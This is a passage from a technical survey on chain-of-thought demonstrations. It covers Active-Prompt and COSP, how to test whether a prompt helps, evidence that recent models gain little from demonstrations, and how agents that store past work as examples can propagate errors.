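In all these methods, the model has to solve a question before that question can become a demonstration. Active-Prompt has a person write the solutions instead, and uses the model to decide which questions are worth the effort. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, describe these steps:

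1. Take up to 1,000 questions without answers.
2. Sample ten solutions to each.
3. Score how much the answers disagree, using either their entropy or the number of different answers divided by ten.
4. Have a person write rationales and answers for the four to eight questions with the highest scores.
5. Use these as the demonstrations for every test question.

The two scores can rank questions differently. If nine samples give one answer and the tenth gives another, the simple score is 2/10, the same as for a five-five split, but entropy ranks the five-five split as much more uncertain.

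Active-Prompt picks the questions on which the model's answers agree least, and a person supplies the answers. A demonstration may therefore teach the model something even when the model was completely wrong about the question. Without the person, Active-Prompt's choices would fill the prompt with errors. COSP has to rely on the model's own answers, so it picks the questions on which they agree most.

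Diao and colleagues compared this with having the same person annotate randomly chosen questions. Each method used 40 samples per test question and took the most common answer. The table shows accuracy with code-davinci-002:

| Demonstrations | GSM8K | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten by Wei and colleagues | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Random questions, newly annotated | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Most different answers | 82.2 | 80.9 |
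| Highest entropy | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Choosing uncertain questions added 1.5 to 2.2 points on average over choosing random ones. The gain was larger on GSM8K, where the demonstrations came from its own training set. Three of the other datasets have no training set, so their demonstrations came from GSM8K.

The person writes only eight solutions, but the model has to produce 10,000 to select the questions. A cheaper model could do the selection. When Llama2-70B chose the questions, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 78.7% on GSM8K, compared with 77.1% when it chose its own questions and 74.2% with the original handwritten demonstrations.

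Like COSP, Active-Prompt misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, because questions with consistent wrong answers are never sent to the person who could correct them. Checking a few randomly chosen questions as well could reveal some of these errors.

### Starting COSP from five labeled examples

Labels can also make agreement among the model's solutions more informative. Wan and colleagues tested a version of COSP that uses five handwritten demonstrations when sampling the first round of solutions, then adds three generated ones to make eight.

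| GSM8K, % correct | PaLM-62B | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| COSP without labels | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| Five handwritten demonstrations | 30.3 | 16.7 |
| Five handwritten, three generated | 30.8 | 17.7 |

With GPT-3, accuracy was double that of COSP without labels, but nearly all of the gain came from the five handwritten demonstrations. The three generated ones added 1 point with GPT-3 and half a point with PaLM-62B (about 13 and 7 questions out of 1,319), and either increase could be due to chance.

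According to the researchers, GPT-3's agreement had stopped predicting correctness on GSM8K because the task was too hard for it, and the recovery happened because the handwritten examples restored the link. So when a model can barely do a task, it makes sense to write a few demonstrations before generating any.

### Testing the finished prompt

Even a prompt with eight correct demonstrations can lower accuracy. One can check by comparing the model's accuracy with the prompt to its accuracy with zero-shot chain of thought on the same labeled questions. None of these questions should appear in the prompt, and both runs should use the same number of samples per question.

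Suppose there are n questions. The prompt fixes b of them (wrong without it, right with it) and spoils c of them (right without it, wrong with it). Then

gain = (b - c) / n

standard error = √((b + c)/n - gain²) / √n

The standard error is roughly how far the measured gain would typically be from the true gain because of the particular questions in the test. Dividing the gain by the standard error gives a z-score. The conventional threshold is 1.96, because if the prompt makes no real difference, the z-score will be beyond that in either direction only 5% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that a z-score beyond 1 is weak evidence, because it happens by chance 32% of the time.

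The calculation needs a guess at how many questions will change. By the earlier estimate for MultiArith, eight random demonstrations fixed 95 of the 600 questions and spoiled 50, so 24% changed. If we assume 20%, the results are approximately:

| Labeled questions | Standard error | Smallest measured gain that passes | True gain the test would catch 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 points | 12 points | 17 points |
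| 200 | 3.2 points | 6 points | 9 points |

With 50 questions, these figures are a little optimistic. If ten answers change and the prompt fixes eight and spoils two, the gain is 12 points and the z-score is 1.97, which just passes. But ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 11% of the time. An exact test requires nine fixed and one spoiled, a gain of 16 points. With 200 questions and 40 changes, it requires 27 fixed and 13 spoiled, a gain of 7 points.

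Using the same questions for both runs makes the test much more sensitive. If each run had its own questions and accuracy was around 75%, the standard errors would be 8.7 and 4.3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends comparing results question by question, and suggests sampling several answers to each question to reduce noise. But more samples can't make up for too few questions.

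Fifty questions with known answers are enough to detect a drop as large as PaLM-62B's 58 points with Auto-CoT on MultiArith. But Auto-CoT's average gain with text-davinci-002 was 7.9 points, and 50 questions would detect a gain that size only about a quarter of the time. With 200 questions, the chance rises to about 70%. Detecting a 1-point difference, such as the average difference between Auto-CoT and handwritten demonstrations, would take at least 7,700 questions, nearly six times the size of the GSM8K test set.

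Testing whether a prompt helps takes far more labels than ensuring that its demonstrations are correct. Someone with 200 labeled questions could use about ten to build the prompt and the other 190 to test it.

Researchers also shouldn't use the test questions to choose among prompts. If someone tries 20 prompts that make no real difference, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement, assuming the results are independent. Automate-CoT avoids this problem by choosing its prompt on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another.

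## Whether current models need generated demonstrations

Generated demonstrations may well make no difference to a recent model's performance. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, compared open models with and without demonstrations on two sets of math problems, and the stronger models usually did as well or better without them. Most of the demonstrations came from the datasets' training sets and had correct answers, so generated ones with mistakes would be unlikely to do better.

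### Eight demonstrations or none

The researchers tested the Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3 and Gemma 2 families and Ministral-8B, in sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH. The MATH test set has 5,000 high-school competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, so "no demonstrations" here means zero-shot chain of thought.

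In one study, researchers chose eight demonstrations by each of seven methods, including random choice, similarity to the test question and number of reasoning steps. With most models and methods, accuracy was about the same as with no demonstrations, or lower. The researchers also tried different numbers of demonstrations with two sizes of Qwen2.5. On GSM8K, demonstrations occasionally raised accuracy by around 0.2 percentage points, or about three questions out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly every prompt with demonstrations did worse than the prompt without them.

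A model can have similar accuracy with and without demonstrations but get different questions wrong. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K questions wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. The demonstrations corrected 92 answers and made 91 correct answers wrong. This is a net gain of 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 1 point by the formula in the previous section, so the true effect for this model could be a gain or loss of a point or two.

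### A script that took the wrong number

Cheng and colleagues found that scoring errors partly explain why demonstrations looked more useful in some earlier comparisons. OpenCompass and other evaluation tools score GSM8K by taking the last number in the output as the model's answer. Without demonstrations, a model often puts its answer in a box and then mentions another number. On one question about walking speed, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the scoring script took 12 and marked the solution wrong.

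Demonstrations hide this problem because they end with a phrase like "So the answer is 6", and the model copies that ending. The researchers checked this by blanking out parts of the demonstrations while still using the faulty script. Accuracy fell as they removed more, but demonstrations with only the closing phrase left still gave higher accuracy than no demonstrations. When they blanked out the phrase too, the advantage disappeared.

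After they changed the script to read the number in the box, accuracy without demonstrations rose above that of every other prompt. That comparison is unfair because they corrected the scores only for the prompt without demonstrations. The comparison of the seven selection methods is better evidence because it used the corrected script throughout.

This fault probably doesn't explain the gains reported in 2022. Kojima and colleagues, for example, used a second prompt to get the final answer. Some older models still gained from demonstrations after Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring.

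### Replacing half the words

The researchers also tested damaged demonstrations, replacing half or all of the tokens with "XXX" or shuffling all the words. With Qwen2.5-72B, demonstrations with half their tokens replaced could match the intact ones or do slightly better. In most other settings, the damage didn't lower accuracy much either.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, perhaps because their training included many worked solutions. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B gave little attention to the demonstrations while writing its answers. But "ignore" seems too strong, because eight demonstrations changed whether LLaMA3.1-8B was right on 183 questions. Almost any change to the prompt might flip some answers, though.

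The noise test also doesn't show that wrong demonstrations are harmless, because a fluent solution that misreads "the rest" gives the model a mistake to copy and a row of XXX doesn't.

### Models that still gain

With the corrected scoring, LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B all gained significantly from demonstrations. Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3.2-3B did best without them, although both are smaller than LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. So a model's age and training seem to matter as well as its size. The researchers suggest that demonstrations supply intermediate steps that weaker and older models struggle to produce on their own.

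Most published results for Auto-CoT and its successors come from models of this older kind. Pattern-CoT's gains, for instance, were on LLaMA-2. These results are probably a poor guide to how much generated demonstrations would help Qwen2.5-72B, and a worse one for the leading models of late 2026.

However, Cheng and colleagues tested only mathematics, which developers have trained models on heavily. Results may differ on other tasks. In the GPT-4.1 results in the previous section, extra demonstrations helped on some BIG-Bench Hard tasks but not on math.

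### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they might have even less use for demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that examples consistently lowered their model's performance. They advise users to describe the problem and specify the output format instead. They mention this only briefly, in a list of limitations, and give no scores, so it isn't clear how large the drop was or which tasks it affected.

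*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompting improved the performance of smaller models from the R1 series in most settings. On the 2024 AIME competition, the models with 1.5, 14 and 32 billion parameters were most accurate with one demonstration. Additional demonstrations rarely helped, and using two or three often lowered accuracy.

The reported gains are suspiciously large. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy with one demonstration was 467% higher than with a direct prompt. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the model must have scored below 18% with the direct prompt, while Guo and colleagues report 79.8% for the full DeepSeek-R1 on the same competition. A score that low suggests the direct prompt discouraged reasoning or the scoring missed correct answers. Comparing one demonstration with zero-shot chain of thought would be a fairer test of what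 the demonstration adds. The competition also has only 30 problems, so each one changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

The two reports could both be right, since they cover models of very different sizes. But neither gives much reason to include eight generated demonstrations in a reasoning model's prompt.

### What developers recommend

Model developers disagree about whether prompts should include examples. Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including a few for Gemini, although too many can make the model follow them too closely. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, which covers its older o-series models, recommends trying a prompt without examples first. It adds that examples can produce poor results if they don't closely match the instructions.

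The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because most of the examples in these guides are pairs of inputs and outputs that show a format or a preference, with no rationale. In one of Google's cases, a model was asked to choose the better of two explanations of how snow forms. It chose the longer one when it had no examples, and the shorter one after two examples in which the shorter explanation was the right answer. The examples showed the model what the user preferred, which it couldn't have worked out by reasoning. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* similarly uses examples to show a model how to label product reviews as positive, negative or neutral.

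Anthropic comes closer to recommending chain-of-thought demonstrations. *Prompting best practices*, its guide covering models up to Claude Fable 5.2, advises giving each worked example as a problem, a method and an expected answer. Anthropic explains that these examples shape how the model approaches similar problems in its own thinking. In the Japanese-language version, Anthropic also suggests having Claude judge whether a set of examples is relevant and varied, or write more examples from an initial set. Neither step checks whether the answers in the new examples are correct.

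Some of the advice on examples has changed as models have improved. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Multishot prompting*, recommended three to five examples and said that more examples meant better performance. By July 2026, Anthropic had found that examples of how to use a tool limited what its newest models would try (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026). It removed over 80% of the standing instructions from its coding agent, Claude Code, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. But it cut much more than examples, so this doesn't show what the examples contributed.

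OpenAI makes a related point in its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, warning that instructions carried over from older prompts can narrow the model's search for a solution. But OpenAI recommends concrete examples of tool commands for coding with GPT-6 Astra, so the two companies currently give opposite advice on this.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* also warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to information in its context, such as conflicting instructions in a file. If that extends to demonstrations, a wrong one could do more harm than Cheng and colleagues' noise test suggests. All of this advice comes from companies that know their models well, but it doesn't replace measuring accuracy with and without demonstrations.

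### The models that gain most write the worst demonstrations

A weak model can gain from demonstrations because it often gets the steps wrong without them, but for the same reason, many of the demonstrations it writes will be wrong. Without filtering, nearly all of PaLM-62B's demonstrations for GSM8K would have wrong answers. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly would write an average of only 0.4 wrong demonstrations out of eight, but demonstrations could raise its accuracy by at most 5 points.

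Strong models have the same problem with unfamiliar rules. Gemini-Pro, for example, did badly at base-9 addition without demonstrations and well with clean ones. Current models can probably do base-9 addition unaided, so demonstrations might now help as much only with more obscure rules, such as a company's private system for coding invoices. The case for using them there rests on older experiments like this one and on developers' advice. But a model that doesn't know the company's rule can't write correct demonstrations of it. It would guess, and repeated samples might well agree on the same guess. Someone who knows the rule has to write or at least check the demonstrations.

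On ordinary tasks, a stronger model can write the demonstrations for a weaker one. If the stronger model is right 95% of the time, a person would check about 8.4 solutions on average to find eight correct ones. The weaker model could then use those eight as demonstrations for thousands of questions. This makes sense only if the stronger model is too expensive or too slow to answer all the questions itself, or if the data can't leave a machine that runs only a small model.

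Cheng and colleagues tried demonstrations written by Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These generally did better than the usual eight, and on MATH, Qwen2.5-72B was more accurate with six demonstrations from Qwen2.5-Max than with none. Otherwise they gave little or no improvement over zero-shot chain of thought. But the experiment tested them only on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, which hardly needed demonstrations. It didn't include LLaMA3.2-1B or LLaMA2-7B, for which demonstrations from a stronger model would have been most useful.

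Long solutions may not suit a weaker model. In one of DeepSeek-R1's demonstrations, Kalinda and her mother work on a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute and her mother places 2, so they need an hour. R1's solution runs to several paragraphs and includes a second reading of the question. The researchers used at most four of these demonstrations because of their length, and found that the models did not start reflecting on their own work as R1 does.

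Asking the stronger model for a short worked solution is probably better than asking for its full reasoning. Anthropic notes that some of its models may decline to write out their reasoning, which could also be a problem for anyone running Auto-CoT with its original prompt.

### Deciding whether to use demonstrations

1. Start without any. Describe the task, including any special rules and the output format, and run the model on questions with known answers. Fifty are enough to reveal a serious problem, but not a small difference between prompts.
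2. Read some of the answers that the script marked wrong. If they are correct but in the wrong format, fix the script or the instructions. If the format is hard to describe, add one or two examples of it.
3. If the model is now accurate enough, stop.
4. If it fails because it doesn't know a rule or convention, have someone who does know it write a few demonstrations or check generated ones.
5. If it fails because it is too weak for an ordinary task, switch to a stronger model. If that isn't practical, have a stronger model write about eight short demonstrations, and check their answers.
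6. Run the same questions with and without the demonstrations, using the same script and the same number of samples. Keep the demonstrations only if they clearly help. If they don't, the next step OpenAI suggests is fine-tuning.
7. If there are no known answers and nobody can check any, leave demonstrations out when using a current model. With an older or smaller model, COSP's agreement filter is a reasonable thing to try, unless the model gets most questions wrong.

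## Agents that reuse their own past work as examples

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks through a series of actions. The software around it often stores a record of each task and, when a new task arrives, adds the records of similar past tasks to the prompt as demonstrations. This happens automatically, whereas a person writing a prompt can decide to leave generated demonstrations out.

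### From a finished task to a demonstration

One cycle of such a memory works like this:

1. The software compares a new task with the tasks in memory, usually by their embeddings.
2. It puts the closest few records in the prompt as demonstrations. Each record contains a task and what the agent did, such as the code it wrote or the actions it took and their results.
3. The agent does the new task.
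4. The software decides whether to store the new record as well.

Auto-CoT's streaming version also reuses its own earlier solutions, but it takes them from different clusters to keep them varied. An agent usually retrieves the closest matches from its memory, so it risks the "misleading by similarity" that Zhang and colleagues described in their MultiArith experiments.

Some agents get a reliable check from their environment. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the game reports whether the agent has completed a task, such as heating an egg and putting it on the table. An agent that answers customers' emails may get no such report. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that uses known outcomes when available and otherwise infers success or failure from the agent's own comments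 on its work. If the agent wrongly commented that it had succeeded, the memory would presumably record the failed attempt as a success.

### Storing everything or only what worked

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested how much the storage decision matters. They used three agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path over the next three seconds, and one identifies types of network attack. Each started with 100 or 180 records and then worked through 1,200 to 2,400 tasks under four storage rules:

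| What the memory stores | Hospital records, % correct | Driving, % successful | Network attacks, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| What a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| What agrees with the ground truth | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The first two agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. For the network agent, the difference was only three cases out of 1,200. All three agents did best when they stored only correct work.

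Adding records that the language model approved nearly doubled the hospital agent's accuracy compared with the fixed memory, although the only check was the agent's own signal that it had finished. The agent added about 1,780 records, but at 31.4% accuracy it could have answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the new records were wrong. They may still have helped because code that gives a wrong answer can use the right tables and commands. The driving agent did worse with this method than with the fixed memory, even though it had a separate prompt for judging each path.

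The last row requires the correct answer to every task. Xiong and colleagues used the answer key in place of a human reviewer, who in practice would have to check over 2,000 hospital questions. By comparison, a reviewer would need to make only about ten checks for an Auto-CoT prompt for MultiArith.

### Close matches and copied errors

The researchers also found that the more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this the *experience-following property* and also observed it with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A growing memory contains more close matches, so the agent should copy more over time, which is useful if the records are good. However, both similarity measures are running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, so part of the relationship could come from both averages rising as the memory grew.

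A second experiment, on the driving agent, tested the effect of errors more directly. The researchers kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. This is close to the comparison missing from the MultiArith experiments.

The agent did better with the corrected paths from early on. When the memory stored everything, or everything the language model approved, the gap widened as the agent did more tasks. The widening gap is what we would expect if the agent copied a flawed path, stored the result, and later copied that too, which Xiong and colleagues call *error propagation*.

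With the strict storage rule, the gap narrowed instead. After about 2,000 tasks, the agent did slightly better with its own approved paths than with the correct ones. Its own paths were close enough to the correct ones to pass the check and may have been easier for it to follow.

Errors in memory also hurt performance without a feedback loop. When the researchers added random noise to the paths in the starting memory and stored nothing new, performance fell quickly within 500 tasks.

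Records can also be judged by how well the agent does after using them. Xiong and colleagues deleted records that the agent had retrieved at least five times with poor results on average. When they scored the results against the ground truth, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When they used a language model to score the results instead, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, so deleting records based on unreliable scores can be worse than keeping them all.

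### Past successes that mislead

Storing only successful runs is a reasonable default when the environment reports the outcome. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) started with a few human-written examples and added the agent's successful runs on training tasks. On new tasks, the success rate rose from 73% to 89% on ALFWorld and from 75% to 79% on InterCode-SQL, a set of database problems.

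But some of the successful runs led to failures when the agent retrieved them, because they contained bad decisions that happened not to matter the first time. They are the agent's version of a correct answer with a faulty rationale. To find them, Sarukkai and colleagues score each record by the results of the tasks that used it:

Q = (retrievals during successful tasks) / (all retrievals)

If the agent retrieves a record six times during a task that succeeds and twice during one that fails, Q is 6/8, or 0.75. The method then keeps the highest-scoring record for each training task. This score can underrate a record that the agent mostly retrieves for hard tasks, since those would often fail anyway. Such selection methods helped the agent reach 93% success on ALFWorld.

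A run can also be a good solution when the agent stores it and a bad example later. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents records of similar, successful ALFWorld tasks, retrieving ten for each new task. The table shows the percentage of 134 tasks that two sizes of Qwen2.5 completed:

| Retrieved records | 14 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
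|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| Full records of past successes | 20.1 | 69.4 |
| The same, cut to about 2,000 tokens | 23.1 | 80.6 |
| Full records with outdated commands corrected | 82.1 | 88.1 |

Giving the smaller model records of past successes as examples lowered its success rate from 72.4% to 20.1%. The records came from an older setup in which the agent had to word some commands differently. The researchers corrected the wording with a fixed set of rules, which changed 19 of 877 lines, and the success rate rose to 82.1%. Shortening the records barely helped the smaller model but recovered more than half of the larger model's loss, so length probably also mattered for the larger model.

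The same kind of records hurt gpt-5.4-mini as well as Qwen. They lowered gpt-5.4-mini's success rate from 78.4% to 59.7%. With the records, it failed 38 tasks that it had completed without them, and completed 13 that it had failed.

Records from the current setup didn't cause this problem, and the smaller model completed 79.9% of the tasks when it used them. Checking whether each run had succeeded wouldn't have distinguished the old records from the new ones, because all the old runs had succeeded too. An agent that works with real software could have the same problem when an update changes a command.

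### Errors that return in new summaries

Many agents store full records of their past work, which can be long, along with summaries they write for later tasks, such as rules or strategies. A summary is easier to use but can be wrong even when the record is accurate, since the agent has to guess which of its actions mattered.

In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distinguish two ways such a mistake can last. In *propagation*, the agent retrieves a faulty rule and follows it. In *error reproduction*, the agent writes the faulty rule again. Suppose an agent follows a rule to look for the microwave in the cabinets. The record of that task then includes the search, and when the agent later summarizes the record, it may write the same rule again. Deleting the original rule wouldn't prevent this, because the record would remain.

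The proposed remedy, *anti-persistence*, keeps the records but not the summaries. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records and either uses them directly or writes a temporary summary, which can describe useful actions, lay out a plan, or warn against past mistakes. The method chooses among these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks.

The researchers compared this with three kinds of permanent memory. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, then attempted a separate set of test tasks with its memory frozen. Besides ALFWorld, they used WebShop, a simulated online store, and ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The table shows the average success rate over three runs:

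| Model and benchmark | No memory | Records | Summaries | Records and summaries | Temporary summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
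| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

With Llama and Qwen, adding stored summaries to the records lowered success on all three benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, Llama did worse with both records and summaries than with no memory. With Gemma, adding summaries raised success on WebShop and ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld the combination also beat temporary summaries, but by only 2.2 points, and the score for temporary summaries had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs. Stored summaries are apparently less harmful with some models than others, but the experiments don't show why.

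Anti-persistence also chooses how to use the records, so its lead over plain records doesn't come only from discarding summaries. A narrower test ran the same method but kept the summaries for reuse. Llama's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its rate with no memory, and Qwen's fell from 96.0% to 92.7%. Success on WebShop also fell with both models.

None of this shows that error reproduction was the cause, since stored summaries can also do harm when the agent simply reuses them. Wang and colleagues looked for reproduction by flagging summaries that were associated with lower success when the agent retrieved them. In most of six settings, a new summary was more likely to be flagged if it came from tasks in which the agent had used a flagged one. But hard tasks could also produce this pattern, because an agent tends to fail on them whatever its summaries contain.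 The researchers treat the result only as an association.

In a small test of direct reuse, incorrect rules did little harm. Qwen attempted 30 tasks that involved using apps. It succeeded on 23% with no rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with incorrect rules, which is about one task fewer than with no rules.

### Checking a lesson against the original record

An agent could also keep its summaries and look up where they came from. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) first examined how memory causes failures. They collected 355 failures on tasks the agent had completed in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run and attributed 52% of the failures to something the agent had followed from memory. In 20% of cases the stored item was wrong. In most of the others, the agent misused a valid item or applied it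 where it didn't belong.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an object under a lamp. According to a stored rule, the task was finished once the object was beside the lit lamp. The agent followed this rule, even though it contradicted the record it was based on, and failed the task.

WikiTrace links each lesson to the record it came from. The agent is instructed to open the record if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed task. Across eight test sets, the agent averaged 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links added.

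Lee and colleagues also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it usually completed without memory. It failed them 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. When run again without memory, it failed them 9.7% of the time, so many such failures are ordinary variation between runs. The lessons caused some failures but seem to have prevented more.

### Memories labeled by agreement

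WikiTrace and anti-persistence both use reports of whether past tasks succeeded. *MILES* (Tong and Gong, 2026), a method for exam-style questions, can work without such reports. It has the model answer each question ten times and, if enough answers agree, treats the most common one as correct. Tong and Gong set the required agreement slightly below the model's accuracy on a small validation set, so the method does use a few known answers. On a hard test, the required agreement could be less than half of the answers.

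MILES stores general instructions for single steps instead of whole solutions. It builds and uses its memory as follows:

1. For a question on which the samples agree, generate more solutions and divide them into steps.
2. Group similar steps from different solutions, and have the model summarize each group as an instruction. One example is to simplify an expression by substituting variables or factoring.
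3. Train a small classifier for each instruction to predict when using it will lead to the agreed answer.
4. For a question on which the samples disagree, use the classifiers to choose instructions, generate more solutions with their help, and take a vote.

On the 2025 AIME competition, GPT-4.1-mini's samples agreed sufficiently on 17 of the 30 questions. The agreed answer was right on 13 of these and wrong on 4, an error rate of 24%. Taking the most common answer on every question gave an error rate of 46%.

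Tong and Gong then tested whether the four wrong answers did any harm. They retrained the classifiers using only the 13 questions with correct answers, and accuracy was 60.0% instead of 60.3%. The difference is about a tenth of a question on average, well within the variation between runs. The paper isn't clear about whether they also removed the instructions that came from the four questions with wrong answers.

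Storing single steps may explain why the wrong answers mattered so little. A solution can contain several good steps and one bad one. For instance, storing the whole solution about Laurel's baby outfits would show the model a total that leaves out the first 24, while storing its steps separately would still provide a sound example of doubling.

The researchers' own ratings support this explanation. People scored the correctness of individual steps from 0 to 2 without knowing whether the final answer was right. Steps averaged 1.85 when the agreed answer was right and 1.40 when it was wrong. MILES also leaves specific numbers out of its instructions and normally requires at least ten similar steps for each instruction, so a single bad step should have little influence.

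However, the test had little chance of detecting harm. MILES uses its memory only on questions where the samples disagree, which were 13 of the 30. Its overall score of 60.3% is about 18 correct answers, compared with 16 for the version without memory. If the whole memory added only about two correct answers, the effect of four wrong labels would be hard to see. A better test of the explanation would store the same solutions in two memories, one as steps and one whole, then remove the wrong solutions from each. Tong and Gong don't report that comparison.
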